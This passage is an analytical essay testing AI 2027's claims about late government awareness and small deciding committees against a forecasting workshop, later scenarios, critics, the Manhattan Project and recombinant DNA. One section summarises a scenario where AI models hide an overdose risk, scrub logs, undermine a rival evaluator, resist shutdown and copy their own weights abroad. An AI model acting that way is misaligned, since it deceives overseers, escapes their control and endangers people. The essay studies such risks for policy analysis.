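The organisers asked about a system they called AIR-10, for "10x AI R&D multiplier", which makes leading teams ten times faster at research on algorithms and architectures. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 and others one week with the new system, then having judges score the results blind. The AIR-10 multiplier is close to the progress multiplier in AI 2027, which reaches 10 in June 2027.

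Participants estimated how likely it was that a government-led project had built and acquired AIR-10, assuming that AIR-10 first appeared in the US by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model to deploy as it saw fit.

The organisers invited 26 people from a list of 82 candidates, and 11 came. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, with experience in the Defense Department, an Energy Department laboratory, the CIA, the intelligence research agency IARPA and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies. Each participant first worked alone, writing down a forecast and the reasons for it. They then saw one another's answers under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator from RAND, and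 gave final numbers, which the organisers averaged. The participants did not have to reach a consensus.

The average was 34 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. Participants also split the 34 percent among five forms a project might take.

| Form of government-led project | Probability | A reason for | A reason against |
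|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several labs | 14% | The government need not pick a winner | Rival companies may not work well together |
| Contract with one private lab | 9% | The lab is already trying to build the system, and gains funding | The government would have to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the talent | Government labs are far behind industry |
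| Nationalising a company midway | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for quick action | The public and lobbyists would oppose it |
| Compelling a company by law | 3% | A military adversary might pull ahead | Companies want to build it anyway |

If there were a government-led project, participants thought on average that there was a 46 percent chance the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control it. The experts said 53 percent and the forecasters 40 percent. Multiplying the 46 percent by participants' average probability of a government-led project implies roughly a 16 percent chance of a project under military or intelligence control.

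The definition is strict, and AI 2027 would not meet it. When the multiplier reaches 10, in June, the government has a contract, some security staff and a lot of briefings, but OpenBrain decides what to train. The organisers give a similar example that wouldn't count, in which the White House gets a daily report on a training run and has the power to stop it but never does. The other 66 percent therefore includes worlds where officials know everything and leave the decisions to the company, as well as worlds where they know nothing, so the 34 percent doesn't measure the probability that the government learns late.

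Four participants thought that AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had enacted a plan. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after someone had built it and its strategic importance had become clear. Two doubted that officials would realise that a particular training run was on track. One disagreed, saying that the government is probably well aware of progress inside American companies and would not be caught by surprise. So most of the participants who raised the subject expected officials to miss the chance to lead the project.

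The organisers had collected 35 past US innovations in five categories and worked out how often the government had led the work. The share ranged from 23 percent for earlier AI systems to 78 percent for megaprojects. With all five categories weighted equally, the organisers' model gave 59 percent, with an interval from 21 to 88. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates because of these data, but the group's final estimate was still 25 points below the model's.

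An exercise like this records what some informed people believed on one afternoon, and why. If a private lab builds AIR-10 next year, that won't show whether the 34 percent estimate was right, because a single event can't test a probability. Another 11 people might have given a noticeably different average, since the 5 experts and 6 forecasters in this group were 12 points apart. Discussion did not bring their estimates closer together. Their first estimates accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in their final ones, and their intervals became slightly wider. The organisers say that only two studies provide evidence for the accuracy of such methods over decades.

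Each participant's interval was the range in which they thought an ideally informed and rational forecaster's answer would probably fall. Its width reflects how much the participant thought there was left to learn, and it can't be checked against results the way a weather forecast can. The workshop does show that flat predictions about a government-led project are hard to defend. People who knew these agencies from the inside thought such a project was a serious possibility but, on average, less likely than not.

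Tabletop exercises can show what people do when given the president's choices, which a forecast can't. But Adler's account of a single game is weak evidence about how real officials would act, because they also have lawyers, voters and other crises to think about.

### Rival labs and a more competent government

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the dates of AI 2027 but makes two main changes. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when people move to shut it down. Smaller changes include a government that reacts somewhat more competently, slightly easier alignment, and more manipulative AIs.

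An accident leads Congress to act months earlier than in AI 2027, where it takes no action until its subpoenas in October. A hospital network has NeuroMorph's model update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a rarely used safety check to make the system faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find that the model knew about the risk of overdoses and did not tell the engineers. The White House puts more federal staff into oversight jobs at all three companies. Congress passes a bill that requires the companies to give the Energy Department the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of their frontier models for national security tests. The bill also authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

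Competition explains this difference at least as well as competence does. Three companies that need revenue and investment release strong agents to customers, so a failure happens in a hospital, where outsiders notice it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has less reason to release its best models quickly, so their failures happen inside the company.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4, as before. This time the president acts without a committee vote, ordering Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment under the Energy Department's supervision. This gives the president a second opinion from a rival, whereas the president in AI 2027 could ask only OpenBrain whether its AIs were loyal. The second opinion is less useful than it should be because Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it casts enough suspicion on Elara-3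 that the human scientists can't reach a clear finding. The White House and selected congressional committees get the full report, and the public gets a redacted one. The president then has Agent-4 shut down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

The White House does not set up an Oversight Committee until November, after using the Defense Production Act to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Close allies get seats with votes on a limited set of decisions. In this scenario, the president has already decided to move the computing power before the committee exists, with Congress partly informed and the public aware of the argument.

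The improved government still loses most of what it was trying to protect. At the start of October, Agent-4 let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Nobody in Washington or at OpenBrain noticed, so a faster briefing would not have helped. Agent-4 then spreads its weights across the internet, offers its services to dozens of governments, and helps bring the world close to war. By the end, the AIs have agreed among themselves to divide up space, with a quarter going to the United States and its allies. Elara-3 persuades the White House to make its last important choice, which is to bargain instead of calling the bluff of hostile governments. That works out because Elara-3 happens to be honest. In the race ending of AI 2027, officials rely on Agent-5 in much the same way.

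The author changed several assumptions together, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better officials. The author thinks the final deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into war, and chose the version where it holds partly because it was easier to write.

### Vance's answer and the critics

Vice President Vance discussed AI 2027 with the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," Vance said. He worried that if the US paused, China might not, and that Americans would then be "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

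SE Gyges, in a long critical response to AI 2027, took this as a sign that the scenario had failed. Gyges argued that people read it as a recommendation, whatever its authors intended, and took from it a warning about losing to China. The plot encourages that reading because only the American AI ever has a chance of being aligned, which makes safety and American victory look like the same goal. Gyges also found it suspicious that in the better ending the government closes down OpenBrain's competitors and sells it their computing power, which would suit a company in OpenAI's position very well.

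Commenters replying to Gyges pointed out that Washington has treated new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, and that getting a vice president not to dismiss a pause is a good outcome for one piece of writing. They added that China refuses to slow down in both endings, so the endings differ in whether the Americans do. Another commenter disagreed, and thought a pause would lose every time if it was presented to policymakers as a choice between safety and beating China.

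One interview can't settle which side is right, since nobody recorded what Vance thought before he read the scenario, but his answer complicates the lateness claim. By May 2025 Vance, a very senior official, had already encountered the idea that AI might escape human control and had thought about the drawbacks of a pause. He was far ahead of the fictional president but still had no policy. A government can be warned early and still fail to settle on a policy because of what it expects a rival to do.

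Kokotajlo agrees that the fictional administration is a poor one, and says AI 2027 shows "an incompetent government being puppeted/captured by corporate lobbyists". Part of the criticism therefore does not apply to him, because he and Gyges both think a company with influence over the president is dangerous.

The more basic disagreement is about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. That would give courts, regulators and legislators years to adapt, so a small committee would have little chance to decide everything before they caught up. Gyges makes the related objection that if AI replaced most white-collar work, the world would change too much for politics to go on as AI 2027 describes.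 The reply was that the scenario leaves only four months between the first big job losses and the government's decision about Agent-4, too little time for widespread disorder.

AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander gives the strongest version of the team's answer in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he expects that even a nimble and competent government would have trouble responding to an intelligence explosion that takes a year or two. Recent events give some support to each side. In July 2026, some 15 months after AI 2027 appeared, Axios described a Trump administration that had only just come around to the idea of AI safety. That is fairly quick for an institution, but in AI 2027 the whole path from the first briefing on Agent-2 to the committee's vote takes eight months.

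### Plan A, a government that acts well

In July 2026 the AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario that recommends what governments should do. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions, according to the summary of his interview in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

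Even this government starts late. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little, and by the 2028 election power has gathered in the president and a handful of tech chief executives, in the summary by the company SmarterX. What finally convinces officials is a run of shocks that Alexander calls "Mythos moments", after the Anthropic model. In the 2028 campaign the candidates argue over five policies, which Kokotajlo went through with Lawfare in August 2026:

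- Plan D, the default, is to race as fast as possible.
- Plan C is to slow down by a few months for safety while keeping the lead over China, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months.
- Plan B is to slow down and hold China back by force if necessary, with anything from strict export controls to sabotage and military strikes.
- Plan A is a deal with China to build up slowly and in the open, with each side checking the other.
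- Plan S is to shut everything down.

The winner picks Plan A. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make, and trace the existing ones, partly through customer records. Each government moves its chips to licensed datacentres that the other can audit. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

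Some datacentres only answer customers' questions, and limits on the connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training new models. Conversations there stay as private as they are today. The others do the research and training, and everything that happens in them becomes public except the model weights.

That openness is the team's answer to the problem of officials finding out too late. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a regulator is just a few people, who may lack expertise or end up serving the companies. They would have to notice a worrying practice, realise that it was worrying, and then get the company to stop. If the research is public, scientists anywhere can spot such practices and recognise the danger. Openness would also help people who might overrule a president. Kokotajlo asked how the Supreme Court could judge whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally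 when the justices don't know how the AIs were trained or what they are doing. Favouritism would be easier to spot as well, because anyone could see whether a regulator was punishing one company for something another was doing freely.

The plan makes sure that the new datacentres can be destroyed if the deal collapses, which would return everyone to roughly the computing power they had at the start. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. Without this fail-safe, if the deal fell apart after the world's computing power had grown a hundredfold, the race would restart at about ten times its old pace.

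Critics of Plan A have mostly focused on its politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. These are the terms Washington would be least likely to accept. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

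*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement only lets each side see what the other is doing. In the scenario, American experts want to ban a type of training that Chinese regulators think is fine. The US president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the US has one too. This is a version of the committee claim, since two leaders settle the matter between themselves, but here the public has watched the dispute develop and knows what it is about.

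In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, a staff member at the evaluation group METR calls total transparency a very tall order and considers a more limited system with outside audits more likely. Such a system would bring back some of the dependence on a few well-placed people that Kokotajlo wants to avoid.

Plan A is deliberately optimistic about the government, and the team does not claim that officials will behave as it describes. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen. He now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He thinks serious regulation in the US would be easier to achieve than a deal, because Americans want it whatever China does, and that it would make a deal more likely. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise his position,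 the US should regulate first, invite China to match it, and build up the government's own expertise in AI.

There are small signs of movement on both fronts. The US and Chinese heads of state agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), though a dialogue falls far short of inspecting each other's datacentres. After Plan A came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the petition, and Kokotajlo took their response as a sign that the companies were backing away from Plan D.

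## The atomic bomb, 1939–1945

Aschenbrenner's model for a national AI project is the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. It cost about two billion dollars, and most of the people running the war did not know it existed. That secrecy should make it an easy test for both claims to pass. But the president knew before the project began, and the people who learned late were mostly other officials. The committee most like the one in AI 2027 could only give advice.

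| Who | Learned | How | What was still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Roosevelt | October 1939 | A letter signed by Albert Einstein | Whether to build a bomb |
| The secretary of war and the army chief of staff | Late 1941 | The government's research chief | How to build it, and what for |
| A few congressional leaders | 1944 | Private briefings | Whether to go on paying |
| President Truman | April 1945 | The secretary of war and the project's commander | Whether, where and when to use it |
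| The rest of Congress and the public | 6 August 1945 | A White House announcement | What to do with it after the war |

### Two years of warnings

The physicist Leo Szilard largely drafted Einstein's letter, and an economist, Alexander Sachs, took it to Roosevelt. Einstein warned that uranium might make possible an extremely powerful new kind of bomb, and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt created a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). In its official history, the U.S. Army (1957) calls the first appropriation very modest, and the work went slowly for two years.

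Better evidence came from Britain in the summer of 1941, when the MAUD Committee, a group of physicists, concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and could probably be ready in time to affect the war. The British sent their reports to Briggs, who put them in his safe without showing them to his committee, as the physicist Mark Oliphant discovered on a visit that August. So Roosevelt learned very early that a bomb might be possible, but almost two years passed before he learned that it was practical. Secrecy and Briggs's caution both contributed to the delay.

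Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's new wartime research office, ended it. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* recounts that he met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941 without waiting for an American review to confirm the British findings. He told them what a bomb might cost, how long it might take and how uncertain the project was. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research and development, but to get permission before producing anything. Roosevelt added that he could find a way to pay for it.

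Roosevelt confined policy to a Top Policy Group of six: himself, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, Bush, and Bush's deputy James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's August 1945 account of the project, records that only Wallace, Stimson and Bush attended the group's meeting on 16 December 1941.

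This comes close to the committee claim, since a few men decided that the United States would try to build the bomb and almost nobody else knew enough to object. But none of them represented a company, and Roosevelt was free to accept or reject the advice of the other five. Roosevelt himself had little information. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who commanded the project from 1942, said in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum that as far as he knew Bush was the only channel to the president, apart from some talks with Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins. Groves felt no pressure from the White House and didn't know whether Roosevelt ever asked about the project's progress.

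### The people nobody told

In a December 1942 report to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall, *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush proposed that the president ask Congress for at least $315 million early the next year. Congress provided money on that scale without knowing what it was for. In 1944, as the cost grew, the War Department told a few congressional leaders about the project. One of them, House Speaker Sam Rayburn, helped get the funds approved without an open debate.

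Harry Truman came close to discovering the project on his own. As a senator he led an investigation of waste in war contracts, and in 1943 it touched on one of the project's sites. Stimson asked him to leave the matter alone, and Truman trusted him and did so. Roosevelt still did not tell him about the project after Truman became vice president in January 1945.

Some company executives had better information. Groves needed DuPont to build the plant that would make plutonium, so in late 1942 he told its president, Walter Carpenter, what the project was for. That was more than two years before anyone briefed Truman.

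Secrecy also kept information from people who needed it for their work. According to the army's history, the strategic planners never took atomic weapons into account, and a brigadier general who innocently suggested looking into atomic energy was intensively investigated. Secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union, whose spies had been reporting on the project for years, so Stalin knew about it before Truman did. In AI 2027, Chinese leaders are likewise better informed than Congress.

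### Truman's briefing

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. According to the U.S. Army, Truman first heard about the bomb from James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice. Stimson also raised it in the first days, but he did not press the matter because of the strain Truman was under, as he explained on 24 April in his *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945). Truman received the full briefing on 25 April, 13 days after Roosevelt's death. Groves came in by the back door to avoid the press (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*).

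Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Truman that within four months the country would probably have a weapon that could destroy a city with a single bomb. He spent most of the memorandum on what would follow. He warned that the United States could not expect to keep its monopoly, that a small nation or even a group might one day build such a weapon in secret and use it without warning, and that controlling it would take inspection rights that nobody had ever contemplated. He did not raise the question of whether to use the bomb. In a background report for the meeting, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), Groves put the force of each bomb at 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. He expected the first around 1 August and wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

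Truman was briefed too late to influence the bomb's design, although he still had 103 days before Hiroshima and, on paper, every question about using the bomb was open. *Four Days in May* (Malloy 2009) shows that the scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, had designed the bomb to flatten lightly built houses by blast. By December 1944 the head of the laboratory's ordnance division was asking only which Japanese city to bomb first. Truman could refuse to use this bomb or send it somewhere else, but he could not have one suited to a different kind of target.

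Historians disagree about how much of a decision that left Truman, and Burr summarizes their positions. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman made a real decision, choosing among forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans. Malloy goes further, finding that senior American officials argued about where, when and how to use the bomb, but finding no evidence that any of them, including Roosevelt, ever considered whether to use it.

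If Malloy is right, briefing Truman earlier might have changed little. Stimson, the best-informed member of the cabinet, had known about the project since 1941, but he too put off the question of targets until the bomb was nearly finished, and he ended up in much the same position as Truman. This weakens the claim that late briefing explains what went wrong.

### The Interim Committee

Stimson told Truman in the memorandum that he was setting up a select committee. It would advise the War Department on postwar problems until secrecy eased, and then recommend action to the executive branch and Congress. All its recommendations would go to the president first. Truman approved, and the body became known as the Interim Committee because its founders expected Congress to create a permanent one after the war.

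The Interim Committee had eight members, with Stimson as chairman. His deputy was George Harrison, president of the New York Life Insurance Company and a consultant in Stimson's office. Ralph Bard came from the Navy Department and William Clayton from the State Department. Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, the president of MIT, supplied the scientific knowledge. Byrnes, who held no government post at the time, was Truman's personal representative. The Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* lists notes of eight meetings between 9 May and 19 July 1945. Marshall and Groves attended some of them as guests.

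A Scientific Panel of four physicists with leading positions in the project advised the committee. Its members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the brother of Karl Compton.

On paper, this committee somewhat resembles AI 2027's Oversight Committee, but the outsiders were different. Harrison was the only member who ran a large company, a life insurer. The contractors had one session with the committee, on 1 June, when executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide discussed the plants they had built or equipped. The committee wanted to know how long the Soviet Union would need to catch up, and Atomic Archive puts the estimates of the American lead at three to ten years. The government owned the plants and the bombs, so it could question the executives as witnesses without giving them a say.

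The Nuclear Museum quotes Groves's remark that Stimson had created the committee "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show that the War Department had not decided everything alone. Groves had reason to play the committee down, since he had already organised the choice of targets through a different body. But a committee can be useful as cover, as it is for the White House in AI 2027.

### Four days in May

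Malloy reconstructs the days around the Interim Committee's meeting of 31 May from diaries and memoranda. Those days show most clearly how the committee handled its one famous question, the use of the bomb against Japan. The other body, the Target Committee, was made up of air force officers and Los Alamos scientists. On 28 May it chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata as targets. It also agreed to ignore the industrial areas, which were small and scattered around the edges, and to aim for the centre of each city.

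Stimson and Marshall met the next day without knowing any of this. Marshall suggested using the bomb first on a purely military target, such as a large naval installation. If that was not enough, they could name several manufacturing centres and warn people to leave. Earlier that afternoon, at a meeting about surrender terms, Stimson had favoured softening the demand for unconditional surrender but said it was the wrong time to do so. He wrote in his diary that the meeting was awkward because he could not mention the bomb in front of some of the people there. Malloy thinks postponing the decision on terms was highly significant, because officials went on to plan the bomb's use without settling what surrender they would accept.

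On 30 May Stimson asked Groves for the target list. Groves tried to delay, saying he wanted to show it to Marshall first. Stimson replied that on this matter he was "the kingpin" and had the report brought to him. He refused to approve the three targets, objecting most strongly to Kyoto. He had visited the city in the 1920s, and he worried about how the world would judge the United States after the war.

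This information lag occurred inside a single department and lasted only two days. It ended because a cabinet secretary demanded a document that his subordinate did not want to give him.

The Interim Committee took up the subject on the afternoon of 31 May, after Marshall had left. The minutes record little of the argument. Over lunch some members had discussed a harmless demonstration, and Oppenheimer and Groves said that only an attack on real buildings would be enough. Stimson then concluded, with what the minutes call "general agreement", that the United States would give no warning and could not concentrate on a civilian area, but should try to make a profound psychological impression on as many people as possible. Conant suggested that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses.

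Groves knew that the Target Committee had decided to neglect such plants and aim for the middle of the city. Malloy finds that he apparently did not correct Conant or Stimson, then or later. The air crews chose their own aiming points for the greatest damage to the city as a whole. So the Interim Committee's members thought they were recommending one kind of target, and the air force hit another. The closest match in AI 2027 is OpenBrain's reassurance to the president in August, though OpenBrain was a company with something to sell and Groves was a general in Stimson's own chain of command.

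### Whether it decided

The committee finalized its view on 1 June. According to the minutes, it agreed to Byrnes's proposal to advise Stimson that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and without prior warning. It acknowledged that choosing the target was essentially a military decision. Unlike the committee in AI 2027, it did not count votes and could not issue orders. Stimson reported to Truman on 6 June. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) wrote that the committee's conclusions were similar to his own, but that he had reached his independently.

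The army's historian insists that the final decision to use the bomb was Truman's "and his alone". Legally it was, but the evidence that he made it at a particular moment is weaker. On 18 June he met the military chiefs to consider landing 766,700 troops on the Japanese island of Kyushu. According to the minutes, published by Teaching American History in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, he asked about casualties and reinforcements and then approved the plan. The minutes record no comparison between the landing and the bomb. John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, recalled that when he brought up the bomb at this meeting, there was a sense of shock even in that small group.

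The order to use the atomic bomb went out on 25 July. Malloy notes that an acting chief of staff issued it, Stimson approved it personally, and Truman almost certainly discussed it but never signed it. It listed four cities and directed the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so the bombing of Nagasaki required no new decision in Washington.

This history only partly supports the committee claim. Perhaps two dozen people had any influence on the decision, but they did not make it together in one meeting or by a vote. Engineers fixed the type of weapon, officers drew up the target list, Stimson crossed out Kyoto, the committee endorsed what was largely under way, and Truman let it proceed.

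### The Franck Report

The organised dissent came from Chicago, where scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory had mostly finished their part of the work and so had more time to think about the consequences. On 2 June Arthur Compton told them about the committee and invited their views, a day after it had made its recommendation. Seven of them, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, finished a report on 11 June.

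Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, described themselves as a small group of citizens aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, because scientists elsewhere already understood the basic physics. Cornering the uranium supply would not work, since the Soviet Union was bound to have some. Having more bombs would not make the country safe, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and American cities were unusually good targets. The remaining option was international agreement, which depended on trust. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust, so they recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

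They argued that anyone who thought agreement was hopeless should want even more to delay revealing the bomb, since the arms race would start the next morning and every month of delay would add to the American lead. They guessed that other nations might need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Franck took the report to Washington to give it to Stimson. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton had attached a note pointing out that the report left out the lives the bomb might save. Army censors later inked over parts of every copy. They replaced a statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" with milder words about military tactics, and removed one full sentence.

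During the atomic bomb project, someone tried to take a warning to the top of the government, but it was only delivered to a committee, whereas in AI 2027 nobody takes the alignment team's memo to the White House.

The four physicists on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel had to answer it. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, dated 16 June 1945, they wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also disclaimed any special competence in political, social or military problems, the kind the Chicago group had raised. Oppenheimer later said that they "didn't know beans about the military situation". On 21 June the committee agreed with its panel. The dissenters still gained something, because the panel had also recommended telling the Soviet Union and other allies about the bomb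 before it was used, and the committee now advised Truman to mention it to Stalin at their coming conference.

It is uncertain whether Stimson read the report. Harrison summarised its main arguments for him in a memorandum of 26 June, which Burr includes, so he probably knew what it said. The next day Bard, the committee's navy member, broke with the committee's recommendation and called for a preliminary warning to Japan. Some evidence suggests that he raised this with Truman in person, but Bard later denied it, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

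Compton polled more than 150 of the Chicago scientists, and about two-thirds favoured some kind of preliminary demonstration, on either a military objective or an uninhabited place. Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) collected about 70 signatures in July but reached neither Truman nor Stimson before Hiroshima. The scientists used official channels and nobody leaked, so the public pressure that tips the vote in AI 2027's better ending could not form.

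### Who could have stopped it

On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no further bomb be dropped on Japan without his express authority. He had also backed Stimson's decision to spare Kyoto. In both cases civilians clearly overruled the military, which is evidence against the idea that officials had lost control of the programme.

Britain held the only formal veto outside the American government. In the wartime Quebec Agreement, the two countries had promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. A British field marshal gave that consent on 4 July at the Combined Policy Committee (1945), through which the two countries coordinated the work. The Interim Committee had already recommended dropping the consent clause.

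Congress had nothing comparable, although its expected reaction influenced the debate over using the bomb. The Franck Report responded to the argument that taxpayers would demand a return on so much money. The prospect of later scrutiny could therefore be a reason to use the bomb, whereas in AI 2027 fear of exposure mostly restrains the committee.

After Hiroshima, legislators could act, and they soon rejected the committee's work. The notes of the Interim Committee (1945) for 19 July list Kenneth Royall and William Marbury among those present. They were drafting the War Department's bill on the postwar control of atomic energy, which went to Congress that October. Scientists from the project, including Szilard, campaigned against it because they thought it left the military too much power. Congress dropped the bill and passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the programme to a civilian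 commission and set up a committee of senators and representatives to oversee it.

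## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1978

In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists published a warning in three scientific journals, whereas the Chicago scientists who worried about the bomb had to send theirs up through the project's own channels. The biologists had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another, weren't sure it was safe, and asked everyone in the field to hold off on some experiments. Officials heard in time to act, which counts against the claim that governments learn late. The case gives more support to the claim about joint committees, because for more than a year almost all the people drafting the rules were scientists from the same field.

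The technique depends on enzymes that cut DNA at particular points. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends that join to any DNA with matching ends. A researcher can open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry, add a gene from a fly, a frog or a person, and put the loop back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign gene too. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut.

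### From a phone call to a published halt

Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, raised the first objection privately in June 1971, when he telephoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Berg asked around, including among virologists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, and postponed the risky step that autumn. A few government scientists therefore knew about the concern three years before the public did.

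By June 1973 the problem extended beyond one man's experiment. At a Gordon Conference, an informal summer meeting of specialists, Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. By one account, Boyer had promised Cohen to keep the work quiet. Before the meeting ended, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and to publish their request. The Academy received the letter about five weeks later, *Science* printed it in September, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

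Berg felt some urgency by the following spring. According to Time's *Doomsday*, researchers were asking for plasmids to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), known as the Berg letter, 11 scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a cell. They also asked the NIH director to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

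Boyer and Cohen both signed the letter calling for a pause, although they had as much to lose from one as anyone. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as universally observed. Congress took a little longer to respond. The Senate held a hearing on genetic engineering in April 1975, nine months after the letter (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Senators had earlier warning than most people, since the biochemist Arthur Kornberg had told a Senate subcommittee in 1968 that molecular biology was close to results with large social effects.

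### Asilomar

About 150 scientists from the United States and 12 other countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for the meeting, and Berg drew up the final list of guests. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they file no stories until it ended. David Baltimore of MIT opened by telling the audience that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

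The scientists came close to failing. Working groups had drafted recommendations for plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms, and each group suspected that outsiders were about to restrict its research. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and suggested that even the secretary of labor might gain authority over the rules. Fredrickson thinks this session did more than the science to unite the scientists, because they now wanted to show the world that they could finish what they had started.

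The organisers wrote a statement overnight that sorted experiments by estimated risk, matched each class to a level of containment, and deferred the riskiest. In the morning the British delegate Sydney Brenner forced a vote on one sentence, "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and it passed easily. Just after the first lunch bell, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Four or five people opposed it, including Cohen, who objected that he hadn't seen the final wording, and James Watson, another signer of the Berg letter, who wanted the moratorium lifted without such detailed restrictions.

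The new NIH committee met for the first time the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Within about 24 hours, a statement approved by a show of hands among people one scientist had invited had become government policy. This is the closest the case comes to the committee claim.

### The NIH committee and its one sanction

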